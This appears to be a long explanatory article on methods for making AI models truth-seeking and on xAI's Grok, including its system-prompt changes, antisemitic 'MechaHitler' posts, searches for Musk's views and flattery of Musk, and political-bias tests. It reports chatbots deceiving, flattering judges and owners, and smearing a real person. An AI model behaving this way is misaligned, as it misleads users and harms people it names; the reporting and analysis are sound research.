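The correlation between a model's average score and its accuracy also varied by field. It was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge, where models with higher scores tended to be less accurate. The researchers suspect that models share more starting assumptions in scientific fields. If they are right, the method is weakest on contested questions, where people and models start from different assumptions. Qiu and colleagues prove that a large and varied enough pool of models can make up for such differences, but their proof requires a limit on how much the models differ.

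Peer prediction can also reward the majority for being wrong together. In one test with four models, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones once two or more of the models were deceiving. Using a much smaller expert mostly avoided this. But shared mistakes are a more likely problem than shared lies, because developers train most models on much the same text. Gastroenterologists in the early 1980s would have scored very well, because one doctor's mistaken view of ulcers was an excellent predictor of the next doctor's. Barry Marshall's correct answer, that bacteria were to blame, wouldn't have helped an expert predict what his colleagues would say.

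### Beliefs that fit together

Consistency methods check a model's answers against each other. If a model assigns a 70% chance that a $15 minimum wage would eliminate jobs and a 60% chance that it would eliminate none, at least one of those probabilities must be wrong. A developer can find such errors without knowing anything about economics.

In 2025 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues had a model search for the set of labels that made each label easiest to predict from the others, a property they call mutual predictability. On TruthfulQA and two other tasks, training on these labels worked about as well as training on the correct ones.

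*Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* extends the idea to answers in ordinary prose. The model answers a list of questions separately. It then answers each question again with all the other questions and answers in its prompt, and repeats this for several rounds so that its answers gradually become more consistent. This made the model less likely to put acceptability ahead of accuracy, and further rounds seemed to increase the effect. The method didn't reliably reduce other faults.

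The researchers also found that more consistent models ranked higher on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), even after controlling for the length and style of answers. They use this ranking as a gold standard, but it comes from users' votes. The correlation therefore shows that consistent models tend to be popular, but a developer would turn to consistency to avoid relying on popularity.

A second, more useful finding came from measuring consistency, which required another model to predict the answers. Base models predicted them best, and larger base models did better than smaller ones, whereas larger finished chatbots did worse than smaller ones. The researchers suggest that pretraining optimizes for truth and later training for what people prefer. This overstates the case for pretraining, which also teaches popular errors, but it fits the evidence that later training introduces new preferences.

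Beliefs can be consistent with each other and still be false. The model that Slocum and colleagues trained to believe that cakes bake at 450°F applied the belief in related tasks, so it would probably have done well on a test of consistency. Economists have two coherent accounts of the minimum wage. In one, employers competing for workers already pay them what their work is worth, so a higher minimum makes some of them too expensive to employ. In the other, workers have few employers to choose from, which lets those employers hold wages down, so a higher minimum can draw more people into work. A model could adopt either account and answer every related question consistently. It would need evidence about labor markets to choose between them, and the right account may differ from one town to the next.

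### Debates in front of a judge

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a judge who knows less than they do. The proposal assumes that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. A human still has to judge the debate, but at least hears the case against each answer before deciding.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested this on 121 claims about COVID-19, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones. Experts had labeled each claim true or false using journal articles. The judges were 34 Americans with mainstream beliefs about the pandemic and 34 with skeptical ones. Each judge gave an opinion on a claim, then either watched two copies of GPT-4o debate it for three rounds, with the option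 to question them, or questioned a single GPT-4o adviser, and then gave an opinion again. The adviser argued for a side picked at random, so it was wrong about half the time.

| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before single adviser | After single adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream beliefs | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Skeptical beliefs | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

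Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points in both groups. Rahman and colleagues emphasize a benefit of 15.2 points for mainstream judges, but that figure compares accuracy after a debate with accuracy after seeing the adviser. Most of the gap between the groups arose because the adviser made mainstream judges less accurate. When these judges started with the right answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one, they ended up wrong in about 60% of sessions. For skeptical judges, the difference between debate and adviser could be due to chance.

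Judges were also less overconfident after debates. Their confidence ratings had a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.231 after debates, compared with 0.335 after talking to the single adviser. A judge who said "50% sure" every time would have scored 0.25. Judges did only slightly better than that after debates, and they did worse after talking to the adviser because they were too sure of their wrong answers.

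The comparison makes debate look somewhat better than it should. Few people use a chatbot that picks its side at random, and the study had no group of judges who questioned an adviser trying to be accurate, and no group who only read the articles. The claims are also only partly like the contested questions on which a developer most needs help. The public disagrees about them, but scientists had published evidence clear enough for experts to label them. Nobody can compute a judge's accuracy on a question that divides the experts.

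Replacing the human judges with AI gave mixed results. GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time after a debate, almost the same as the human judges. When the researchers gave it the age, politics and pandemic beliefs of one of the human participants, its accuracy rose to 78.5%. Rahman and colleagues see this as a promising way to supervise advanced models. But GPT-4o was judging debates between copies of itself, so a false belief that all three shared could have gone unchallenged.

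### What debaters believe

That possibility matters because a debater's own beliefs affect how well it argues. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) had four models debate 145 questions without agreed answers, most of them moral dilemmas. Beforehand, they asked each model the questions repeatedly and in different words, and counted the side it took as its belief. A weaker model judged the debates.

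Models were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed. The researchers take this as support for the assumption behind debate, which it is when the models' beliefs are accurate. But if both debaters have learned the same misconception from their training text, the one arguing for it has the advantage. Oddly, another model that compared the arguments in pairs rated arguments against a debater's own beliefs as better, especially in clarity and relevance.

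Carro and colleagues found a new form of sycophancy when they described the judge's outlook to a model and let it pick its side. It tended to pick the one the judge would like, even though it believed the opposite. When the debaters took turns, the one that spoke second in each round had a significant advantage, since it could answer everything its opponent had said and its opponent couldn't answer its last argument. Developers can fix this by having both sides submit their arguments at the same time. Stopping models from choosing sides to please the judge is harder, unless developers assign the sides.

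Debaters with different beliefs might catch more of each other's errors. In *Social Reasoning in Machines*, a master's thesis at the University of Bath, Pecher (2026) argues that earlier experiments on debates between models gave inconsistent results partly because the models were too alike and too cooperative. Pecher found that debate among a suitably varied set of models significantly improved their answers, even when the models did poorly alone.

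The thesis starts from Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber's theory that people are lazy when they defend their own views but careful when they check other people's. On one well-known logic puzzle, about 90% of people fail alone, while small groups succeed 70–80% of the time if at least one member sees the answer, because the others can check it once somebody explains it. Contested questions rarely have answers that can be checked so easily. Card and Krueger and their critics Neumark and Wascher published data and arguments for years, and neither side persuaded the other.

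### Separating "someone claimed it" from "it is true"

Forecast scoring, peer prediction and debate change how a developer rewards answers. Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who now directs research at the nonprofit LawZero, wants to change what the model learns from. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026) describes a design called Scientist AI. Its central part, the Predictor, takes a statement and gives the probability that the statement is true. It doesn't chat or pursue goals.

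Unlike ordinary pretraining data, Scientist AI's training data would use one form for people's claims and another for statements about the world. Most text would be recorded as a claim, with its author, source and date. The World Health Organization's mistake would appear as "On 28 March 2020 the WHO tweeted that COVID-19 is not airborne", which is true. The plain form, "COVID-19 is not airborne", would be for direct measurements, computed results, proven statements and hypotheses whose truth the Predictor has to estimate.

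Training connects the two forms. Whenever the data record that somebody claimed *x*, the system has to evaluate "*x* is true" as one possible explanation, alongside others, such as that the author was copying or had something to sell. The Predictor's target is the posterior, the probability of *x* after an initial estimate, the prior, is updated on all the evidence.

An example shows why the source records matter. Suppose a claim starts at even odds, and a certain kind of newspaper prints it 80% of the time if it is true and 40% if it is false. One article doubles the odds, to 2 to 1. Ten articles by reporters who each checked independently would raise them to 1,024 to 1. But if nine of the papers copied the tenth, the odds would stay at 2 to 1. Training a model only to predict text does little to make it treat these cases differently, because the claim appears ten times in both.

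Bengio and colleagues also avoid rewarding the Predictor for the effects of its answers. Its training doesn't use raters' approval, so flattery earns it no reward. The developer also doesn't reward it for how its published forecasts turn out. A model rewarded that way could earn more by making its forecasts come true, for example by predicting a bank run and so starting one. Events after a forecast can enter the data only for a later round of training, as one more observation.

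The weakest part of the design is the labeling step, which decides what counts as a measurement and what counts as a claim. Bengio and colleagues list requirements for this step but say they don't provide a finished algorithm. The main rule is to be cautious and treat most sources as claims. That works for tweets, but the evidence on the minimum wage is harder to sort. A restaurant manager's reply to a survey is a claim about how many people work there. A payroll record looks more like a measurement, but somebody entered the figures and somebody else chose which restaurants' records to collect. Labeling one study's data as measurements and another's as claims would partly settle the argument before the Predictor starts.

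Some sentences, such as "Red is the best color", look like facts but express preferences, and the system would record only that somebody said them. The researchers limit their argument about accuracy to claims that are definitely true or false, and they don't promise convergence on moral truth. The Predictor would treat published theories as hypotheses and give each a probability based on how well it fits the direct evidence, without having to accept scientific consensus. In principle, it could have favored bacteria over stress as the cause of ulcers.

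Whether it would do so in practice depends on assumptions that the paper leaves to future experiments. One is that "*x* is true" will usually prevail over other explanations, because a single fact can explain why many different people assert the same thing. This is plausible for the boiling point of water, but a shared political loyalty can also explain thousands of matching claims. On a politically contested question, the Predictor would have to estimate how much each explanation contributes.

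The posterior can also be wrong even if the Predictor finds it. The researchers list too little data and a bad prior among the possible causes. Two careful economists can read the same studies and reach different probabilities because they began with different views of how labor markets work. Scientist AI's developer would likewise have to choose a prior. The paper's guarantees of accuracy hold as data and computing power grow without limit, and it offers mathematical arguments rather than results from a trained system.

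### Seven ways of not seeking the truth

If truth-seeking were a single skill, a developer could train it on questions with known outcomes and expect the model's answers to all other questions to improve too. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* directly tests this idea. The researchers listed seven ways a model can fail to seek the truth and looked for a measure of each.

| Failure | Measure |
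|---|---|
| Hiding conceptual confusion behind technical detail | Ratings by an AI judge that uses debate |
| Putting acceptability ahead of accuracy | The same AI judge |
| Repeating common wisdom where a new idea is needed | The same AI judge |
| Confirmation bias | How well the model's first belief predicts the way its reasoning will change that belief |
| Sycophancy within the model's reasoning | How much worse the model reasons when the user backs a false answer that is easy to justify |
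| Inconsistent beliefs | Mutual predictability |
| Vague statements that nothing could disprove | How much an answer helps another model predict the results of web searches |

The measure of confirmation bias doesn't require correct answers. If reasoning moves a model's confidence in a claim from 70% to 80% on average, the model should have started at 80%. An ideal reasoner's current belief therefore can't be used to predict its next change of mind. The researchers counted it as bias when they could predict that a model's reasoning would strengthen its initial belief. Models with more of this bias did worse at forecasting events and assessing academic papers.

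The AI judge had a less secure basis. After calibration on three human-labeled examples, its ratings on a set of difficult conceptual questions had a correlation of about 0.6 with people's. Two panels of reviewers agreed roughly as well in an experiment at a machine learning conference in 2021. But the researchers don't know whether the ratings would stay reliable if a developer trained a model to score well on them. The ratings also imitate human judgment, so using them still relies partly on raters.

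Six of the measures seemed usable. The measure of vagueness failed, since the models' predictions hardly agreed with one another and the results did not correlate with LMArena rankings. The researchers suspect that accidental word patterns obscured the useful information. The lack of a working measure of vagueness matters for contested questions, where a model can always avoid being wrong by being vague.

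Next they trained models on one measure and tested them on the others. About half the time, the training didn't help or made the model worse on a measure it hadn't trained on. Training on one of the other measures never improved accuracy on forecasting questions. Only two pairs showed a clear benefit. Training for consistency also reduced confusion on conceptual questions, and training for accuracy also made forecasts more consistent. In both cases, the training and test questions came from the same field.

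In a separate study, researchers tried many system prompts on about ten models and measured how accurately the models forecast events and assessed academic papers. Prompts that improved accuracy on one task were no more likely than other prompts to improve it on the other. The researchers conclude that truth-seeking is a set of loosely related abilities, and that developers will need a separate measure for each. They describe the study as preliminary, but the result is discouraging for anyone who hopes that training a model on elections will also make it right about economics.

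### Rewarding a model for considering more

The most interesting exception to this pattern was a method called reasoning coverage training. It is designed for questions that have no correct answer on file, only human-written arguments of mixed quality. The developer lists the considerations in a human answer and rewards the model for the share of them that it mentions. If the human answer contains five considerations and the model mentions four, its reward is 0.8. The reward doesn't drop if the model raises a point the human writer missed or disagrees with the writer's verdict. Fine-tuning on the same answers would have pushed the model to copy both the gaps and the verdict.

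The researchers took their questions from books, recent highly cited scientific papers and a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The trained model improved greatly on other subjects and on other measures of truth-seeking. It learned to make use of much longer reasoning, which prompting alone had not achieved. It also began to write its answers like forecasting reports, with a probability for each belief, though neither its training questions nor its rewards involved forecasts.

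This is the most promising result in the study for contested questions, because it lets a developer use an argument without deciding who won it. But the reward, as described, carries no penalty for irrelevant or false considerations, so a model could raise its score by listing everything it can think of. The researchers had the impression that the training made models better at coming up with considerations but didn't obviously improve their judgment.

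Changing the system prompt was the only method that reliably helped across the different failures, and it requires no training. On forecasts, the best and worst prompts differed by about 0.02 in average Brier score. The best and worst models differed by 0.07, though the largest model was about a hundred times the size of the smallest. A developer can therefore gain almost a third as much accuracy by choosing the right prompt as by choosing the right model.

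Training on forecasts also made models less inclined to put acceptability ahead of accuracy. But it worked poorly in combination with coverage training when the researchers trained a model for coverage and then on forecasts, even though the two methods seem complementary. On the minimum wage, for example, coverage training could lead a model to mention New Jersey's restaurants, the payroll records and the CBO's estimate, and forecast training could teach it how much weight to give each. The researchers advise developers to choose one method or the other according to what the model is for.

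## What happened with Grok

xAI, the company Musk founded to build TruthGPT, has relied heavily on the system prompt to change the views of Grok, its chatbot. It has rewritten Grok's standing instructions many times, sometimes within days of a complaint from Musk. Because xAI has published many of those instructions, outsiders can compare them with the answers Grok gave.

### A left-leaning start

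xAI opened Grok to paying users of X in December 2023, and they soon got progressive answers about climate change, social justice and transgender identity. Rozado gave it the Political Compass test, on which it came out left-wing and libertarian, slightly more so than ChatGPT. Musk replied that the chart exaggerated the problem, but promised "immediate action to shift Grok closer to politically neutral".

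When the psychologist Jordan Peterson complained too, Musk blamed the training text, saying the internet was "overrun with woke nonsense", according to TechCentral. That plausibly explains part of it, since OLMo 3's training text also leaned left. But some of Grok's views may have come from OpenAI's models, even though Musk built Grok to correct ChatGPT. That same month Grok refused a request by citing OpenAI's policies, and Igor Babuschkin, xAI's chief engineer, explained that Grok's training text from the web had accidentally included ChatGPT's answers. In April 2026 Musk testified that xAI had also partly used distillation from OpenAI's models, which means training one model on another's answers, though he may have been talking about later versions of Grok.

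xAI did not explain how it would carry out Musk's promise. By the spring of 2025 Musk was sharing research that placed Grok nearer the political center than its rivals, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. X users had also begun asking Grok to settle their arguments, so it was now answering contested questions in public.

### Two changes that xAI called unauthorized

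In February 2025, shortly after xAI released Grok 3, users asked it which one person in the United States it would execute if it could. It sometimes named Musk or Trump, and xAI changed the system prompt to stop this. Users then found another instruction in the prompt, to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". While that instruction was in place, Grok avoided naming either man when people asked who spread the most misinformation on X.

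Babuschkin said an employee who had come from OpenAI had added the line without approval (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). xAI removed it. Babuschkin also said the company deliberately leaves its prompts unprotected so that users can see what it asks Grok to do.

The line controlled which evidence Grok used. Grok searches the web before it answers many questions, and an instruction to skip every source with a certain conclusion would mislead even a model that weighed the remaining sources perfectly. The line was a very poor standard for truth because it judged sources by what they concluded about two people.

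On 14 May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to people who had asked about something else. Musk had promoted this claim, and a few weeks earlier Grok had written in replies to users that no trustworthy source supported it. xAI said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company fixed the problem within hours. Many journalists suspected Musk's influence, but xAI never named the person responsible.

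Part of Grok's mistake was applying an instruction where it was irrelevant. An instruction about South Africa is still in the prompt when the user asks about baseball, and the model has to infer that it doesn't apply. Slocum and colleagues had to guard against a similar problem when they trained false claims into models.

During the incident, Grok told journalists at *The Guardian* that its creators had instructed it to treat the genocide as real, which was close to what xAI later admitted. A few days afterwards, Grok questioned how many Jews died in the Holocaust. It blamed the same modification and said the problem was fixed, but still falsely claimed that academics debated the number. A chatbot can repeat instructions in its prompt, but it has no reliable record of what its developer has changed or why. Musk made the same point in August 2025, when X briefly suspended Grok's account and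 Grok gave users a political explanation. He replied that the suspension was an error and that Grok didn't know the reason for it.

xAI responded to the May incident by publishing its system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The prompts told Grok to be "extremely skeptical", as techyes' *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts* reports, and named truth-seeking and neutrality among its core beliefs. They also told it not to defer blindly to mainstream authority or media. That is good advice for a question like infant sleep in 1970, and poor advice for one like the Holocaust, where the mainstream account rests on overwhelming evidence.

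Publishing the prompts was still more than most competitors did. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (July 2025) found that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had disclosed nothing about the system prompts of their most advanced models.

### "Politically incorrect"

In June 2025 Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" after it told a user that right-wing violence in America tended to be deadlier than left-wing violence. On 4 July he announced that xAI had improved Grok significantly. Over that weekend, according to PolitiFact, xAI added instructions to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as long as those claims were well substantiated.

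Users noticed a change at once, and *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) describes their complaints on the morning of 8 July. The posts became much worse later that day, when Grok praised Adolf Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and repeated a phrase that the far right uses to blame Jews for bad events. In one thread, users were discussing an account under the name Cindy Steinberg that had celebrated the deaths of children in the Texas floods. Grok identified a woman in an unrelated photograph as Steinberg and treated her surname as significant. The account belonged to a troll, and the woman's name tag showed a different name. Grok's claim was therefore false as well as offensive, and it failed the condition that xAI had attached.

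xAI deleted many of the posts, removed the "politically incorrect" line and stopped Grok from replying in text. The next day Musk said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please".

On 12 July xAI apologized and said, more specifically, that an update to code outside the language model had brought back some older instructions for about 16 hours. They told Grok to be "maximally based" (internet slang for stating unpopular opinions without apology), not to fear offending politically correct people, and to match the tone and language of the X users it was answering. This made it liable to copy extremist posts. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, pointed out that one of the sentences xAI blamed was missing from the history of its published prompts, so anyone who read the published version on 8 July would not have seen all the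 instructions xAI considered responsible.

Nobody outside xAI can be sure which instruction caused the worst posts. The timing supports xAI's account, because the published line had been in place for about two days before those posts, and xAI restored it on 15 July without another outburst on that scale. But the restored line ran without the older instructions. Both sets of instructions pushed Grok in the same direction, so the published line may have made the older ones more harmful.

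### How a few words can call up a speaker

xAI wanted Grok to state well-supported facts even when they might offend someone. Anthropic asks for something similar when it tells Claude to be plain where the evidence is clear. The difference may lie in the wording. "Politically incorrect" and "based" are labels that certain people on the internet apply to themselves, and those people share many other habits and beliefs.

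On the persona hypothesis, an instruction changes how much weight the model gives to each type of writer. To take invented numbers, suppose the model starts with almost all its weight on ordinary writers, 1% on people who are blunt but careful with evidence, and 0.1% on provocateurs. Suppose also that the label fits the blunt writers 20 times as well as it fits ordinary ones, and the provocateurs 100 times as well. Finally, suppose a hostile thread on X, with an instruction to match its tone, makes provocateurs another 10 times as likely relative to the other two groups.

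| What the model has read | Ordinary writers | Blunt but careful | Provocateurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 98.9% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| The label | 76.7% | 15.5% | 7.8% |
| The label and the hostile thread | 45.2% | 9.1% | 45.7% |

The label alone partly achieves what xAI wanted, since blunt but careful writers gain the most weight. Provocateurs dominate only when the thread adds to the label's effect. This would explain why a prompt could seem fine when its makers tried it on ordinary questions and then fail on X. It also fits both Musk's account and xAI's.

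This explanation is an inference, because no outsider has been able to examine Grok's internal activity during the incident, but evidence from other models supports it. GPT-4.1 moved far to the right politically after fine-tuning on conversations about country music, and emergent misalignment also spreads from one trait to others. Developers who accept the explanation should describe the conduct they want rather than the kind of person who behaves that way. "If the best-supported answer is likely to offend, give it and explain the evidence" would probably be a safer instruction, though xAI would still have needed to test it on hostile threads.

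### Why Grok 4 looked up Musk's opinions

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, the day after the antisemitic posts. Users soon noticed that when they asked for its opinion on subjects such as abortion or the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, it often searched X for Musk's posts before answering. Willison tried this with a question about which side Grok supported in the conflict and saw it run such a search. He found nothing in the system prompt that told it to.

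According to xAI's explanation, which Willison quotes, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, identified xAI as its maker, and looked for what xAI or Musk had said in order to align itself with the company. xAI also said that Grok 4 had kept calling itself "MechaHitler" because it had no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the web and found the jokes about the previous week's posts.

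xAI then added a line saying that responses "must stem from your independent analysis", and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. The explanation is believable, because it accounts for the searches without a hidden order and matches what Willison found in the prompt. It is also more worrying in one respect than an order would be. Nobody needed to tell Grok to follow its owner, because it could learn from public text who owned it and conclude that his opinions mattered. xAI can delete an instruction, but it can't delete what the internet says about Musk. Outsiders also can't rule out that something in the later training encouraged the habit, because xAI publishes its prompts but not its training examples.

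### What The New York Times measured

In September 2025 *The New York Times* published the most systematic study of these changes. Its reporters put 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organization at the University of Chicago, to Grok through xAI's service for programmers. To recreate older versions of the chatbot, they combined the model with the system prompts xAI had used at different times (The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* describes the method). They could do this only because xAI had published its prompts. eWeek's *Elon Musk’s AI Chatbot Struggles to Provide Neutral Political Answers* (2025) reports that they analyzed thousands of answers.

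The Decoder gives these examples of how the instructions and answers changed:

| Date in 2025 | Instructions | Example of an answer |
|---|---|---|
| 16 May | The version after the "white genocide" incident | It could not say whether left or right had been more violent "without neutral statistics" |
| 6 July | Give "politically incorrect" answers | The left had been associated with more violent incidents since 2016 |
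| 11 July | Be more independent and do not "blindly trust" the mainstream media | The idea of potentially infinite genders, which Grok had endorsed on 8 July, was "subjective fluff" |

By 11 July, the updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the 41 questions, particularly those about government and the economy. But its answers to about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to a passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025).

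The reporters also tested a version that xAI sells to businesses without these instructions. Its answers to the same questions were much more neutral, similar to those of ChatGPT or Gemini. This is strong evidence that the prompt caused most of the slant, because the underlying model was the same. The Decoder concludes that the slant was a deliberate editorial choice. Given Musk's public complaints, the attempt to shift Grok's answers does seem deliberate, but he is very unlikely to have wanted Grok to move left on abortion. Perhaps an instruction to distrust authority makes Grok answer like a libertarian, who would be to the right on taxes and to the left on abortion. This guess explains the answers on discrimination less well.

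One change followed a complaint from Musk especially closely, with no new evidence to justify it. When a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilization, it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk promised to "fix that by morning". WBUR (2025) reports that the answer then changed to low fertility rates, a longstanding concern of his.

The study measured the political direction of Grok's answers, not their accuracy. Many of the NORC questions are about values, so a move to the right on them is neither an improvement nor an error. The reconstructions were also imperfect copies of the chatbot on X, which reads the surrounding thread and sometimes ran on instructions that xAI hadn't published. For example, the reporters' May version declined to answer the question about violence, but the chatbot on X answered it in June.

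### Has the left or the right been more violent?

This question has factual content, so it tests truth-seeking better than most of the others. By the sorting rule described earlier, it depends on a definition, because "more violent" could refer to deaths, attacks, injuries, arrests or property damage, and these measures don't all give the same answer.

Right-wing attackers have killed far more people than left-wing attackers since 2016. Three attacks by white supremacists, at a Pittsburgh synagogue in 2018, an El Paso Walmart in 2019 and a Buffalo supermarket in 2022, killed 44 people. Daniel Byman and Riley McCabe of the Center for Strategic and International Studies counted 112 people killed in right-wing terrorist attacks over roughly the past decade and 13 in left-wing ones. Counting attacks instead of deaths gives the El Paso shooting no more weight than an attack that hurts nobody.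 But counting deaths leaves out one of the most serious political attacks of the period. In 2017 a left-wing gunman shot at Republican members of Congress who were practicing baseball, gravely wounding one of them but killing none of his victims.

What counts as an incident matters even more. If arson, vandalism and fights at demonstrations count, the unrest after the police killing of George Floyd in 2020 adds many incidents. Researchers would attribute most of these to the left, if they assigned them a political side at all. Researchers also have to decide whether to count the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021 as one incident or as hundreds of assaults. With a low enough threshold and the right counting rule, someone could defend the claim that "the left has been associated with more violent incidents".

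It is also hard to decide which attackers belong to each side. In July 2016 a gunman angry about police shootings of black people killed five officers in Dallas. Some researchers would class him as left-wing, while others put black nationalists in a category of their own. Many attackers have confused or mixed motives, and some white supremacists despise the Republican Party.

The choice of period can also reverse the answer. Byman and McCabe found that in the first half of 2025, left-wing attacks and plots outnumbered right-wing ones for the first time in more than 30 years. The numbers were small, and most of the change came from a sharp fall in right-wing attacks. In July 2025, the correct answer for "this year" could therefore have differed from the correct answer for the period since 2016, at least by number of attacks.

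A good reply would be that right-wing attackers have killed far more people since 2016, that counts of incidents depend on what they include, and that the balance of attacks shifted in early 2025. Grok's May answer was too cautious, because there were usable statistics on deaths. Its June answer about deadliness, which Musk objected to, was supported by several studies. By July, less than two months after the May answer, xAI had moved Grok to counting incidents without giving a threshold. That answer would give most readers the wrong impression about deaths, and a better one was already available.

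### Praise for Musk

On 17 November 2025 xAI released Grok 4.1, after two weeks of quietly testing it on users and comparing their reactions to different answers. The technology site Gizmodo found it more "eager to please". Within days, users noticed that Grok praised Musk extravagantly. It ranked him above LeBron James for overall fitness, gave him a good chance of beating Mike Tyson in a boxing match, and compared his intelligence to Leonardo da Vinci's. Users then competed to get the most absurd compliment, and Grok agreed that Musk would have risen from the dead faster than Jesus.

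Musk said that Grok had been "unfortunately manipulated by adversarial prompting", meaning questions designed to make a model misbehave, and many of the replies disappeared. His explanation fits the question about Jesus, but it fits less well for the comparison with James, which is an ordinary question with an easy answer. xAI disclosed no change to the prompt that would explain the praise, so the cause can only be inferred. Feedback training may have made Grok generally more sycophantic, or Grok may have learned a specific association between itself and Musk, like the one behind its searches in July. Asking the same questions about another billionaire would help distinguish these explanations, since a generally sycophantic model should flatter him too.

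xAI had told Grok four months earlier to form its views independently of Musk. If that instruction was still in force, it was not enough to prevent the praise. An instruction can stop a model from searching for its owner's posts, but the model may have already learned to favor him.

### Grok in 2026

xAI no longer exists as a separate company. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought it in February 2026 and renamed it SpaceXAI in July. In October Musk agreed to change the name again, to SpaceXSI, after President Trump began promoting the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" (Reuters' *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026)).

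xAI's stated aims have stayed much the same. It describes Grok as "maximally truth-seeking" and committed to political neutrality. In 2026 Musk and xAI promoted Grok 4.20 as the only chatbot that wasn't "woke", pointing to its answers to selected questions, as Andrew Mark Miller reported for Fox News. Selected answers are weak evidence, and researchers have since compared Grok with its rivals more systematically.

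The company also kept its prompts public. SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a May 2026 summary of the repository, describes separate templates for the chat assistant, the X account and a feature that explains posts. Other companies would do well to copy this transparency, but its value depends on whether the published prompts match the ones running, and on 8 July 2025 they did not. Willison suggested that xAI publish each new prompt automatically when it goes into use, instead of by hand.

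Grok 4.7 came out on 21 September 2026. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) presents it as a model for coding and office work that checks its own work more carefully, and claims the company's strongest results so far on refusing dangerous requests. The announcement doesn't discuss political answers or quote the current system prompt, but it does say that Grok 4.7 has a new, larger base model and went through longer reinforcement learning. The 2025 experiments therefore can't show how Grok answers now. An instruction that was harmless in Grok 4 might make Grok 4.7 answer as a different character, so the company would have to test its prompts again with each new model.

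## Testing whether the finished model is truthful

A company that calls its model truth-seeking can usually cite a test on which the model did well. The test may have measured factual accuracy, political balance (even treatment of opposing camps) or calibration, and a model can do well on one of these and badly on the others. The best-known recent tests of chatbots' politics measure balance, and some also measure accuracy, but none measures calibration.

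### Why a balanced answer can mislead

How much balance an answer needs depends on the evidence. If a user asks whether vaccines cause autism, giving each side a paragraph would wrongly suggest that researchers are split. Researchers are split on the $15 minimum wage, so a model that gave only one side's case would mislead the user even if every sentence were true. A test that only counts how often a model gives both sides can't show whether it did so on the questions where researchers disagree.

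A test might have 100 questions. On 50 of them the evidence is divided, on 40 it clearly supports a claim popular on the left, and on 10 it clearly supports a claim popular on the right. A perfectly accurate model would give both sides on the first 50 and appear to lean left by four to one on the rest. With a different choice of questions, the same model would appear to lean right. A model that gave both sides every time would get a perfect score for balance but mislead users on the 50 questions where the evidence is clear.

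Balance is a better measure where people disagree about values. Nobody can look up whether the death penalty is just, and a chatbot that argues for only one answer pushes its users toward that answer.

### How slanted the answers seem to Americans

In 2025 Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford University asked Americans to judge the slant of chatbots' answers. They put 30 political questions to 24 models and showed people the answers in pairs, without naming the models. They collected 180,126 ratings from 10,007 people, according to their summary, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *New data on the political slant of AI models* (2025). Nearly all the models seemed left-leaning, even to many Democrats. The Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that people saw a left lean in nearly every model's answer on 18 of the 30 questions.

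Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that respondents rated Google's Gemini models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted. A simple instruction to be neutral made the answers seem less slanted and made Republicans modestly more interested in using the models.

This is good evidence about how the answers come across, but readers can also see slant in a plain fact that helps the side they oppose. Most of the researchers' topics involve trade-offs between values, so perceived slant is reasonable to measure, but the ratings provide little evidence about accuracy.

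### The Washington Post's test

In June 2026 *The Washington Post* put the same researchers' questions to newer models (Schaul 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). Each model had to answer in no more than 30 words, and a reporter marked whether the answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* gives the full percentages, and The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* lists the model versions.

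| Model | Only left-leaning | Only right-leaning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 80% | 3% | 17% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 7% | 23% |
| Arya (Gab) | 50% | 3% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 43% | 0% | 57% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% | 33% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 7% | 0% | 93% |

Arya's result is the most surprising, because Gab, the right-wing social network behind it, says it built the model on conservative principles. GPT-5.5 endorsed abolishing the Electoral College, raising taxes on the wealthy and adopting single-payer health care. Gemini gave both sides even when asked whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources, and no other model offered an argument for conquest.

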